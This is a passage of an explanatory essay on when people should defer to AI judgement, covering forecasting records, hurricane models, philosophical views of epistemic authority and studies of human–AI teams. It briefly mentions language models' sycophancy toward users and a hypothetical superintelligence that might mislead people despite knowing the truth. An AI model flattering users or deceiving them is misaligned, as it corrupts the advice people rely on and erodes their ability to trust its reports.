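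Research on violence risk provides a stronger objection. Psychologists who assess offenders often use structured professional judgement, in which they rate a fixed list of proven risk factors and then decide the overall risk themselves. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* summarises several large reviews. One covered 73 samples with 24,827 people and found no significant difference in accuracy between this method and formulas. A 2025 review found that structured tools predicted better than unstructured judgement. An expert can therefore make the final decision without losing accuracy, at least after working through the same evidence in every case. These findings call for some caution, because studies by a tool's designers, whether the tool was a formula or a structured guide, reported about twice the predictive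 power that independent studies found.

### The record in 2026

Meehl's formulas needed many similar past cases, but AI systems built on language models can now forecast one-off events for which nobody has a formula. The forecasting site Metaculus compares the best of these systems with professional forecasters on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by 0.26 points per question. That is a statistical tie, since two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 93% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still ranked above every AI system, and a team of all 274 systems trailed the professionals by 12 points, so the tie applies only to the best systems.

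ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, offers similar evidence. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. The institute acknowledges the problem with the dates. Good Judgment also pointed out that forecasts by one older model, GPT-4.5, had almost exactly matched the prediction-market prices it was shown. A user gains little from a machine that repeats the market price. The Metaculus comparison avoids the problem of old human forecasts because its professionals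 answer new questions each season.

The best machine now predicts hurricanes' paths better than experts do. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, reports that Google DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts up to early September 2026. Its advantage was as much as 30% for forecasts five days ahead. Part of that gap exists because official forecasters give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady, since an evacuation is hard to plan around a forecast that shifts every six hours.

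The centre's forecasters have begun to defer to DeepMind's model. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October, they kept their forecasts close to the model's, although most physics-based models showed a weaker storm on a different path. The centre's director, quoted in KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, cited the AI models' record and the inconsistency of the other models. The storm came ashore in the Florida Panhandle, as DeepMind's model had predicted from the start. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy says that not knowing why the model is right makes forecasters "a little uncomfortable".

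### How a person can know that a machine is reliable

Forecasters can learn how good DeepMind's model is without understanding it, because they can compare each prediction with the path the storm eventually takes. For other decisions, there is different evidence of how well a machine judges, or hardly any.

| Evidence available | Examples | Grounds for relying on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes arrive, and someone can score them | Hurricane paths, election results, parole violations | Its record on similar cases |
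| Someone can check the output itself | Computer-checked proofs, voting deadlines | The check, whatever the record |
| Neither | Effects of a policy, events decades away | Its performance on other questions, which may not carry over |

Computers can check even very long mathematical proofs. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Few people could have read the original, but mathematicians can rely on the checking program instead of Claude's judgement. Someone still has to confirm that the statement the program checked is the one mathematicians meant.

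Voters can easily check a registration deadline on an official website, but those who ask a chatbot may not bother. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how and when to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. The error rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the researchers reported comparable results through the ordinary website. A voter who gets a wrong deadline may not discover the mistake until the real deadline has passed. The AI systems that match professional forecasters also use language models,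 so success at a task that is hard for people doesn't guarantee success at one that looks easy.

When nobody can score or check a machine's answers to a question, people can judge it only by its record on other questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists several types of question with this problem. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. It is harder still to test whether the party's victory would cause the crash, because nobody can rerun the election with a different winner. The institute's researchers are therefore testing AI systems on a strategy game, where they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows, but no such substitute exists for forecasts decades ahead.

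### A good average and the case at hand

Even a long, well-scored record of a machine's performance may not show how reliable it is on the case a person has to decide. A machine that is right on 90% of 1,000 cases might be right on 855 of 900 routine cases (95%) but only 45 of 100 unusual ones (45%). An expert who is right 80% of the time on both kinds should follow the machine on routine cases and their own judgement on unusual ones. But they can't learn from the overall figure which kind they are facing, or even that there are two kinds.

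Hurricane models have this kind of uneven record. DeepMind's model clearly beats the official forecasts on a storm's path but only matches them on its strength. Local 10 reports that a European AI model with very good path forecasts in 2025 was worse at predicting strength than a simple average of past storms. Storms that strengthen within hours are especially hard to predict. Kieu (2026), in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, explains that detailed observations are sparse over the open ocean, where much of a hurricane's development happens. A model can therefore have an excellent average score because it predicts ordinary storms well, yet still do poorly on the storms that leave people the least time to escape.

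The obvious remedy is to look at the machine's record on cases more like the present one, but there are many ways to choose those cases. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Grove and Meehl illustrate it with the probability that Meehl, then 75, would die within a year. The probability rose when they added his damaged heart valve, fell when they added his daily five-mile walk, and rose again with another heart condition. Each figure was correct for a different group of men. Narrower groups resemble the individual more closely but contain fewer past cases, and just ten yes-or-no facts define 1,024 groups.

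Grove and Meehl think it would be a mistake to ignore averages in a single case. In their example, a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette once should choose a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers over one with five, even though there will be no second round. An average is the best guide for someone who knows nothing more about the case. But they accept that a rare fact can overrule it, as when a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema and he has just broken his leg.

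People deciding whether to defer to a machine can often use more information, starting with the machine's answer. In one review of tools for predicting violence, 41% of the people rated high-risk went on to be violent, while 91% of those rated low-risk did not. A court therefore has much better grounds for relying on a tool's low rating than on its high one.

An expert's disagreement with a machine is also a reason to trust the machine less. Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, an expert is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 questions in 100, and the machine will be right on 18 of those, or 69%. An expert who knows nothing else about the question should still go with the machine, but with 69% confidence rather than 90%.

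## Should a machine's judgement replace one's own or be weighed with it?

Philosophers disagree about what an expert should do with their own reasons when a more reliable machine reaches a different answer. Supporters of preemption think the machine's judgement should replace those reasons, while supporters of the total evidence view think the expert should weigh it as strong evidence alongside everything else they know. The two views often lead to the same answer, but they can differ on how confident the expert should be and when to overrule the machine.

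### The case for replacing one's own reasons

Preemption comes from political philosophy. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Joseph Raz argued that people normally have reason to obey an authority if doing so helps them act on the reasons they already have. The authority's instruction then replaces those reasons. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it doesn't weigh the law against being in a hurry.

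Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from actions to beliefs. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) describes an authority's belief as a reason for a person to believe the same thing, one that replaces their other reasons. People may treat someone as an authority if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what that person believes than by working it out for themselves. They keep their own reasons but don't rely on them. For example, a patient who defers to a doctor still remembers what they read about their symptoms, but doesn't use it to decide what is wrong.

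The main argument for preemption concerns track records. Lackey (2018) quotes Raz's version in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* before rejecting it. Suppose an investor makes more mistakes than a financial adviser. The investor always forms an opinion first, then gives the adviser's view some extra weight, which sometimes changes the decision. The investor is wrong only as often as the adviser in cases where they end up agreeing, but still wrong as often as before in the rest. The investor would therefore do better to follow the adviser every time. Raz assumes that the investor has no other relevant information, and much of the later dispute depends on that assumption.

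Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one 25%. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green on about 75% of trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time if the order is random.

### The case for weighing

Lackey thinks people should treat experts as advisers, as jurors do when they hear expert witnesses from both sides. One of her objections to preemption concerns a churchgoer who regards a pastor as a moral authority and hears from him that women are morally inferior to men. If the pastor's word replaces everything the churchgoer knows about men and women, the churchgoer can no longer recognise that the claim is false.

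Zagzebski answers that someone can stop counting as an authority by making an outrageous claim. If a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, patients should trust their belief that the dose is too high over their belief that the doctor is a good guide. Lackey replies that patients can notice the problem only by comparing the prescription with what they already know, which means weighing the doctor's judgement with their own. But *Preemptive Authority* points out that some claims that sound absurd are true, such as physicists' finding that solid objects are mostly empty space. The paper defends preemption, in which an authority's judgement replaces one's own, by arguing that it still lets laypeople reject some outrageous judgements.

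Lackey also thinks the track-record argument fails even when judged by track record alone. Someone could give an authority's opinion so much weight that it always outweighs their own reasons, and they would be right exactly as often as someone who replaces their own judgement with the authority's. They could do better by following the authority except when they know it is wrong, but for that they need their own evidence.

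Whether people would gain from making such exceptions depends on whether they can recognise the right cases. Suppose a person is right 99% of the time on the half of the questions where they feel sure and 81% of the time on the other half, for an average of 90%. A machine is right 95% of the time on both halves. If the person keeps their own answers where they feel sure and follows the machine elsewhere, they will be right 97% of the time, which beats the machine. But if they are right 90% of the time whether or not they feel sure, the same policy makes them right only 92.5% of the time, which is worse than following the machine throughout. Weighing the machine's judgement with one's own (the total evidence view) therefore suits people who can tell when they are likely to be right, while replacing one's own judgement with the machine's (preemption) protects others from misplaced confidence.

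Thinking more carefully may not help people who lack this ability. Lackey quotes the philosopher Paulina Sliwa, who argues that someone worried about bias in their moral judgement can't count on further reflection to remove it, because the reflection may be biased too.

### Deference in terms of probability

Probability theory allows a more exact statement of what complete deference requires. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses the example of a weather forecaster. A listener who defers to her completely and learns that she gives rain a 60% chance should also be 60% confident of rain. The general rule is the expert principle:

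P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H)

Here H is any claim about the subject, P is the listener's probability and P′ is the adviser's. Philosophers use a similar rule for objective chance, the Principal Principle, which Ned Hall discusses in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004). Under this principle, someone who knows only that an event has a 30% chance of happening should be 30% confident that it will.

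A listener who follows the expert principle trusts the forecaster both to have all the relevant information and to draw the right conclusions from it. She might fail in either respect. If she is drunk, she may have all the data and still misjudge it. If the listener has secretly been seeding the clouds to make rain, she may reason perfectly and still be wrong because she doesn't know about it. In the cloud-seeding case, Elga thinks the listener should believe what the forecaster would believe if she knew. He calls this treating her as a "guru":

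P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

X stands for the listener's extra information. With a human forecaster, the listener may have to guess what she would say if she knew X. Someone using a language model can type in X and ask again. But language models tend to agree with the user, and *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) lists this sycophancy among the reasons to question reliance on them. The user may therefore find it hard to tell whether a revised answer reflects X or the user's apparent opinion.

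Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If a weather forecaster predicted that it would rain aubergines, listeners should conclude that something was wrong with the forecaster. When people defer only partly, he proposes that they decide how far to trust an adviser without relying on their own reasoning about the disputed question. Suppose two friends, equally good at arithmetic, calculate each person's share of a modest restaurant bill. One gets $28 and the other $280. The first friend has good reason to favour $28, because even before doing the sum, that friend would have expected an absurd answer to be wrong.

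Without this restriction, people could convince themselves that they are the better judge. Someone who took their own side in every disagreement could count each one as a mistake by the adviser, and would soon have an impressive but worthless record of errors. The same could happen to someone who works with a machine and never learns the right answers. If they do learn them, they can check how often the machine was right when its answer looked absurd to them.

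### A worked disagreement

Suppose a person and a machine answer a yes-or-no question to which both answers are equally likely at the outset. The machine is right 95% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the person's. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and Bayes' rule gives the odds that it is the machine:

odds = [m / (1 − m)] × [(1 − h) / h]

Here m is how often the machine is right and h is how often the person is. For this machine, the first part is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. If the person is right 60% of the time, the odds are 19 × 0.4 / 0.6, or about 12.7 to 1, so the machine's answer is about 93% likely to be right. If the person is right 90% of the time, the odds fall to about 2.1 to 1, and the machine's answer is about 68% likely to be right.

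Preemption and the total evidence view agree that a person who only has to choose an answer should go with the machine in either case, but they disagree about how confident that person should be. Someone who replaces their own judgement with the machine's will be 95% confident, even if they are a good judge whose disagreement with the machine should have lowered their confidence to 68%.

The difference matters when people have a third option. Zagzebski discusses Arnon Keren's objection that an investor must either sell or not sell, whereas someone forming a belief can also suspend judgement. Suppose a wrong answer loses four times as much as a right answer gains. Answering is then worthwhile only with more than 80% confidence. At 68%, the good judge should hold back and perhaps order another test, but at 95% they would go ahead. Zagzebski replies that authorities can suspend judgement too,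 and that people will do best by suspending judgement when the authority does. This doesn't fully answer the objection for machines, because a machine can't take a good judge's disagreement into account if it has no information about it.

The calculation changes if the machine has already used all the person's evidence and drawn everything from it that bears on the question. Imagine a doctor who suspects a tumour because of a faint shadow on a scan. The machine has examined the same shadow, given it exactly the right weight and concluded that there is no tumour. The doctor's opinion then provides no new information:

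P(H | machine's answer, person's answer) = P(H | machine's answer)

The machine's answer is still 95% likely to be right, whatever the doctor thinks. People who weigh all their evidence should therefore give their own opinion no weight, so the total evidence view leads to the same conclusion as preemption.

| | Errors unrelated | Machine has fully used the person's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Person right 60% of the time | They disagree on 41 questions in 100, and the machine is right on 93% of those | They disagree on about 39, and the machine is right on 95% |
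| Person right 90% of the time | They disagree on 14 questions in 100, and the machine is right on 68% of those | They disagree on about 6, and the machine is right on 95% |

A person's opinion can be useful even if the machine has seen the same data, because the machine may have misread it. The German screening software, for example, tagged some images as normal, and radiologists found cancer in them. In many real decisions, the person and the machine share only part of their information, which makes it harder to calculate how much weight to give each.

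### Machines as authorities

An epistemic authority is a source more reliable on a subject than the person who consults it. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that some AI systems meet this description and calls them artificial epistemic authorities. Some philosophers think an authority must have beliefs and be able to explain its judgements. Lange finds it very plausible that some machines already serve as authorities, and he takes this as a reason to reject that requirement.

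The track-record argument is especially appealing for such machines because they can be very accurate in narrow fields and don't get tired. Lange thinks the usual objections to preemption also become stronger. Any authority may overlook something a layperson knows, but when a machine has an excellent record and its reasoning is hidden, users may wrongly assume that its answer already accounts for everything they know.

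Lange also develops Lackey's worry that preemption can trap people in communities with irrational beliefs. Members of a cult may still notice that their leader is biased or self-contradictory, but AI systems can shape what people see without their noticing. Lange also thinks these systems give fewer signs of error, such as hesitation or self-doubt. This argument is most convincing for a machine that gives only a verdict. If the machine also reports how confident it is, someone can check whether its confidence matches its accuracy, as meteorologists do with rain forecasts.

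His remaining objection is that people who let a machine's judgement replace their own give up their own reasons and may get nothing in return. A doctor who follows a human specialist can often reconstruct how the specialist reached a diagnosis, but a doctor who follows a machine's unexplained output sets aside their own reasoning without gaining any other understanding of the case.

Lange proposes that people defer to an artificial authority by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference if:

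- the question falls outside the field in which the system has proved reliable
- there is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

He presents this as a total evidence view, but in routine cases his users will behave much like people who preempt. They start weighing reasons when they notice an exception, so the proposal depends, like Lackey's, on how well they recognise one. The last exception is especially hard to recognise, because a doctor may know that a patient recently had an operation but not whether the machine took it into account.

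It can also be hard to tell whether a question falls outside a system's field. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* argues that doctors need to establish what kind of disagreement they have with a machine before deciding how to handle it. A program with a good record of finding tumours has no record of deciding whether a frail patient should have surgery. Lange accepts that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities under his account, but he thinks some narrow medical imaging tools come close if they have had rigorous clinical testing and let doctors question odd results.

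### Experts or instruments?

Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, denies that human experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust from laypeople just because both are somewhat opaque. People often use this comparison to defend trust in opaque AI systems. They argue that most patients can't follow their doctor's reasoning, so they have no more reason to distrust a machine whose workings they can't follow.

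Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison shows only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, and was never meant to prove that AI is an expert. They also argue that AI is unusual in that it may be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems lack abilities that expertise requires. They instead place authority in the "hybrid" agent that a person can form with a system they have properly mastered, and argue that this hybrid can also be an expert.

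The dispute matters less for preemption than it might seem, because Zagzebski applies her theory to instruments as well. Baril, reviewing Zagzebski's 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, notes that it counts even thermometers and satellite navigation systems as authorities. A driver can let a navigation system's answer replace their own sense of direction without thinking of the system as an expert. This deference requires only that the system be more reliable than the driver.

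Whether people compare a medical AI system to an instrument or an expert affects what evidence they can ask for. Lackey describes a cancer specialist, Matilda, who hasn't seen a patient's test results but tells him he has pancreatic cancer because a competent colleague told her so. She may know that the diagnosis is right, but Lackey thinks she isn't in a position to assert it as an expert, because she couldn't answer the patient's questions. A doctor who passes on a machine's unexplained diagnosis is in the same position. People trust a thermometer, which can't answer questions, because others have tested it. They should therefore want test results for a medical AI system too, and if they call it an expert, they should also want it to answer questions.

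### Deferring to a superintelligence

The case for deference would be strongest for a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarises a rule from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which is that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. In the example above, a machine that is right 99.9% of the time would still be about 99% likely to be right if it disagreed with someone who is right 90% of the time. The person's opinion would add nothing if the machine had already used all of that person's evidence.

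But Bostrom's rule concerns what the system believes, and people would see only what it told them. Zagzebski holds that accepting someone's word requires trust in their sincerity as well as their accuracy. A superintelligence could know the truth and still mislead people, so a record of superior knowledge alone wouldn't justify believing what it said. Elga adds that even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because people can't be certain of their own ability to recognise one.

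### Belief without understanding

Someone who defers may end up with a true belief without understanding why it is true. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Christoph Jäger criticises Zagzebski's version of preemption partly for this reason. Zagzebski accepts that people can't acquire moral understanding just by taking an authority's word, though she thinks others can help them reach it. Baril suggests that working out one's own moral and religious beliefs may be part of living well, even if an authority is more likely to be right. Moral questions raise further problems for deference, but understanding matters for factual questions too, since an engineer who knows that a bridge design is unsafe, but not why, doesn't know how to improve it.

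This shows that people sometimes want more than a correct answer, but not that weighing is more accurate. Weighing also doesn't produce understanding by itself, because a person who combines a machine's estimate of 95% with their own hunch understands the subject no better than before. And people can defer to a machine on an answer and still study the reasons for it, as mathematicians can with a proof that only a computer has checked in full.

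Kallestrup and Cavasin (2025), in *Epistemic Deferral, Gnoseology and Intellectual Ethics*, similarly argue that deferring is compatible with thinking for oneself. They think people can inquire for themselves into both questions of value and practical questions, and still defer for knowledge they couldn't acquire alone. They reject the idea that people should seek their own understanding of questions of value but leave practical questions to authorities.

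People who stop gathering reasons altogether take a greater risk. Lackey points out that if they later lose faith in the authority they relied on, they will have little evidence of their own to use instead. Doctors who relied on a machine for years and then discovered a serious fault in it would face this problem.

### How can a novice choose an authority?

Both views assume that people can recognise a better judge, but a novice may lack the knowledge to do so. Lackey thinks this is a particular problem for preemption, because a novice who chooses the wrong authority has nothing left to correct the mistake with. She suggests that novices look for good advisers, because they can tell who explains the subject clearly, answers questions and listens, even when they can't tell which expert is more reliable.

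These qualities are a poor guide to choosing between language models. A model can explain a wrong answer clearly and patiently, and a sycophantic one may seem an excellent listener. Lackey accepts that reliability matters too, but she recommends qualities that a novice can observe without knowing whether the answers are right.

Bell notes that people now also face the novice's problem when two AI systems disagree about a subject the user doesn't know. If the systems' errors are unrelated and the user knows that one is right 95% of the time and the other 90%, the first is about 68% likely to be right when they disagree. Finding out those percentages is the hard part. Elga gives no general method for rating advisers because he thinks the question is too large and varies too much between subjects.

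Machines are sometimes easier to rate than human experts, because researchers can give two machines the same questions and score the answers. A novice can use the results without understanding the subject if the test has enough questions and they resemble the ones the novice would ask. On a test of 100 questions, a system that is right 90% of the time would, by luck, match or beat one that is right 95% of the time about once in ten tries. On a test of 1,000 questions, this would almost never happen.

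Such tests require someone to know the right answers. Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who argues that experts are easiest to identify when there is an independent check that isn't itself controversial, and that moral questions have no such check. Many long-range forecasts also lack one, since nobody can score them yet. If two confident machines disagree about such a question, a novice may have no good grounds for preferring either. Both preemption and the total evidence view then allow the novice to suspend judgement.

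## Does a person working with a machine decide better than either alone?

In the example of the ten scans, Ben got seven right alone, the program got eight, and together they got nine. Real pairs rarely do better together than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well people did with the system's help. Many tested several versions of a task, which gave 370 comparisons in all.

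On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Someone who knew which of the two was better would therefore have had better results, on average, by letting that one decide alone.

Outperforming the better partner is a demanding standard, because the researchers identified that partner after seeing the results. A hospital choosing between a doctor and a program may not know in advance which is better. Where the law requires a person to decide, the comparison with people alone is more relevant. Many of the experiments also measured only overall accuracy, and Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who prevents a few disastrous errors may be worth keeping even if average accuracy falls.

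### The stronger partner and the kind of task

Results depended heavily on which partner was stronger. Where people alone did better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI did better, the pair fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. One team of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design, using AI systems that were right 73% of the time on each task:

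| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the machine. The bird-watchers knew enough to catch many of the AI's mistakes. People judging hotel reviews could hardly tell real ones from fakes, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the AI and would have done better to accept its answer every time.

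The kind of task mattered too. Pairs did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better partner when people chose between fixed options, as in both these examples, but 0.19 better when people created something open-ended. That gain comes from only 34 comparisons and may be due to chance, but chance doesn't easily explain the difference between the two kinds of task. In Vaccaro and colleagues' example of making a picture, a person may have a better idea of what it should show, while the AI can fill in the routine detail.

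In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI both judged the whole case, and the person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned them different parts of a task in advance. Those pairs did slightly better than either partner alone, but three experiments are too few to be conclusive.

### Newer machines and people who get feedback

The AI systems in these experiments are now old, and most were not generative. The same researchers have since built a self-updating review, in which AI agents find new experiments on generative AI and extract the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports on 420 papers and shows the same pattern. People with AI help did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, pairs did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, or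 0.20 worse when eight outlying experiments were excluded.

The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, so few of the experiments could have tested the strongest systems of late 2026. But stronger systems might not help the pair, because in the 2024 review pairs lost most when the AI was better than the person. The newer review found better results when people and AI divided the work, but other differences between the experiments may explain this.

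A more hopeful reading is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. A typical participant judged about 30 cases in a single session and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included experiments that gave people this feedback.

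With feedback, pairs did 0.12 standard deviations better than the better partner, and without it they did 0.17 worse. Both figures are uncertain enough that the true effects could be zero. The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers:

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| AI explained its answers | +0.30 | −0.31 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This would explain why explanations made no clear difference in the original review. But the +0.30 figure comes from 24 comparisons, and none of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. The pattern held when the researchers adjusted for other study features one at a time.

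### What advice adds and what misuse costs

Someone who used advice perfectly could never lose by receiving it, because they could always ignore it. Losses must therefore come from the way people use advice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, express this as a formula:

gain from AI advice = marginal value of its information − penalty for misusing it

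In symbols:

L(person alone) − L(person with AI) = v(A | H) − E[L(δ\*, δ̂)]

Here L is the average loss, a measure of how bad the errors are. H is what the person knows, and A is the machine's answer. The marginal value, v(A | H), is how much that answer would reduce the loss if the person used it as well as possible. The best decision is δ\*, the person's actual decision is δ̂, and the last term is the average loss due to the gap between them. The formula holds for squared error and several other common measures of loss.

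Suppose a valuer's estimates of house prices have an average squared error of 100, and ideal use of a program's estimates would reduce it by 40, to 60. If the valuer's actual estimates with the program differ from the ideal ones by an average squared gap of 55, that gap adds more error than ideal use would remove. The total is 60 + 55 = 115, so the valuer would have done better without the program.

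How much a machine improves a person's decisions depends on what the person already knows. A program that reads X-rays may help a novice a great deal but add almost nothing for an expert who sees the same things in the image. A new version that scores better on tests may be no more useful to the expert, because it may have improved only at spotting what the expert already spots.

### One piece of evidence counted twice

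Amin and colleagues call the share of the machine's information that the person already has the information overlap, and write it as λ (lambda):

λ = facts that both have / all the facts the machine has

If a program uses ten equally informative facts about a patient and the doctor already knows seven of them, λ is 0.7. In the model, misuse comes mainly from correlation neglect, which means treating shared evidence as independent confirmation. For example, a doctor might become much more confident when the program agrees, even though she already knew seven of its ten facts.

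An example from the same paper shows how much independence matters. A disease affects 0.1% of people. The doctor and the machine each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. Among 100,000 people, the doctor alone flags 70 of the 100 who are ill and 999 of the 99,900 who are healthy, so a person the doctor flags has a 6.5% chance (70 / 1,069) of having the disease.

If the machine's errors are unrelated to the doctor's, the machine will also flag 49 (70%) of those 70 ill people, but only about 10 (1%) of the 999 healthy ones. The probability of disease after two flags is then 49 / 59, or 83.1%. If treatment makes sense only above 50%, neither the doctor's flag nor the machine's is enough to justify it alone, but the two together are, which is an example of complementarity.

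Now suppose both read the same X-ray in the same way. Any shadow that misleads the doctor also misleads the machine, and the machine flags the same 70 ill people and the same 999 healthy ones. The second flag leaves the probability of illness at 6.5%. A doctor who takes the agreement as independent confirmation will believe the probability is 83.1% and treat 999 healthy people.

The table shows that the results change a lot if the machine repeats the doctor's verdict in even a small share of cases and judges independently in the rest.

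| Cases in which the machine repeats the doctor's verdict | Ill people with two flags | Healthy people with two flags | Probability of disease after two flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 10 | 83.1% |
| 10% | 51 | 109 | 32% |
| 50% | 60 | 504 | 11% |
| All | 70 | 999 | 6.5% |

Shared mistakes matter so much here because the disease is rare. When the person and the machine make mistakes independently, they almost never both raise a false alarm about the same healthy person, so even a few shared mistakes can outnumber these coincidences.

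### Low, medium and high overlap

To find out when advice does more harm than good, Amin and colleagues model a person who estimates a quantity with a machine's help. Both draw on a common pool of equally informative clues. The person knows how accurate each of them is and weights the two estimates accordingly, but treats them as independent. The average squared errors are:

person alone = 1 / (p + h)

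machine alone = 1 / (p + a)

together = 1 / T + 2λa / T², where T = p + h + a

Here p is how much anyone would know before seeing a clue, h is how much the person's clues add, and a is how much the machine's clues add. If the two estimates were independent, their combined error would be 1 / T. The other term is the error added by overlap, partly because the machine provides less new information and partly because the person counts the shared clues twice.

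The next table sets p and h to 1, so a machine with a strength (a) of 1 is as well informed as the person.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Together is best | Machine alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (λ = 0.45) | Never | Strength up to 1.55 | Strength above 1.55 |
| Medium (λ = 0.67) | Strength up to 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| High (λ = 0.85) | Up to 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When the machine's information overlaps little with the person's, even a weak machine helps, because its new information improves the person's decisions more than double-counting the shared information harms them. The pair decides better than either alone until the machine is considerably stronger than the person.

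With medium overlap, advice from a weak machine, with a strength of 0.3, raises the person's error from 0.50 to 0.51. At a strength of 0.9, the pair's error is 0.49, lower than the person's 0.50 and the machine's 0.53. But the pair does best only within a narrow range of machine strengths. Once the machine is slightly stronger than the person, it does better alone than the pair does.

When overlap is high, the machine gives the person almost no new information, so the pair is never best and the stronger partner should decide alone. The border between low and medium overlap is always λ = 0.5, where half of the machine's information is new. The border between medium and high overlap depends on how much the person knows, and is 0.75 in this example.

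In the model, a person with a much stronger machine loses accuracy by adding their own judgement, which accounts for the main split in the 2024 review. The review gives less support to the prediction that a weak machine can make a person less accurate. When people were more accurate than the AI, they gained from its help on average, which suggests that overlap was low in many of those experiments or that people double-counted less than the model assumes.

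### Radiologists and a program that sees the same X-ray

Chest X-rays are a good test of these ideas because a radiologist and a program can both assess the same image. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to assess X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw some images with no other information, some with the AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The AI had only the image. Accuracy here means how closely the radiologists' and the AI's answers agreed with those of five experienced chest specialists.

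The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but on average its advice did not make them more accurate. Access to clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. An ideal combination of the AI's and the radiologists' judgments would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

They took the AI's advice into account, and it narrowed the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%. The advice helped when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong but did harm when the AI was unsure, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

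Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how the radiologists combined the AI's answer with their own judgement. In the model that fit best, the radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's answer a weight of 0.26 and their own judgement a weight of 0.88, when the correct weight for both was 1. They also treated the AI's answer as independent of what they had seen themselves.

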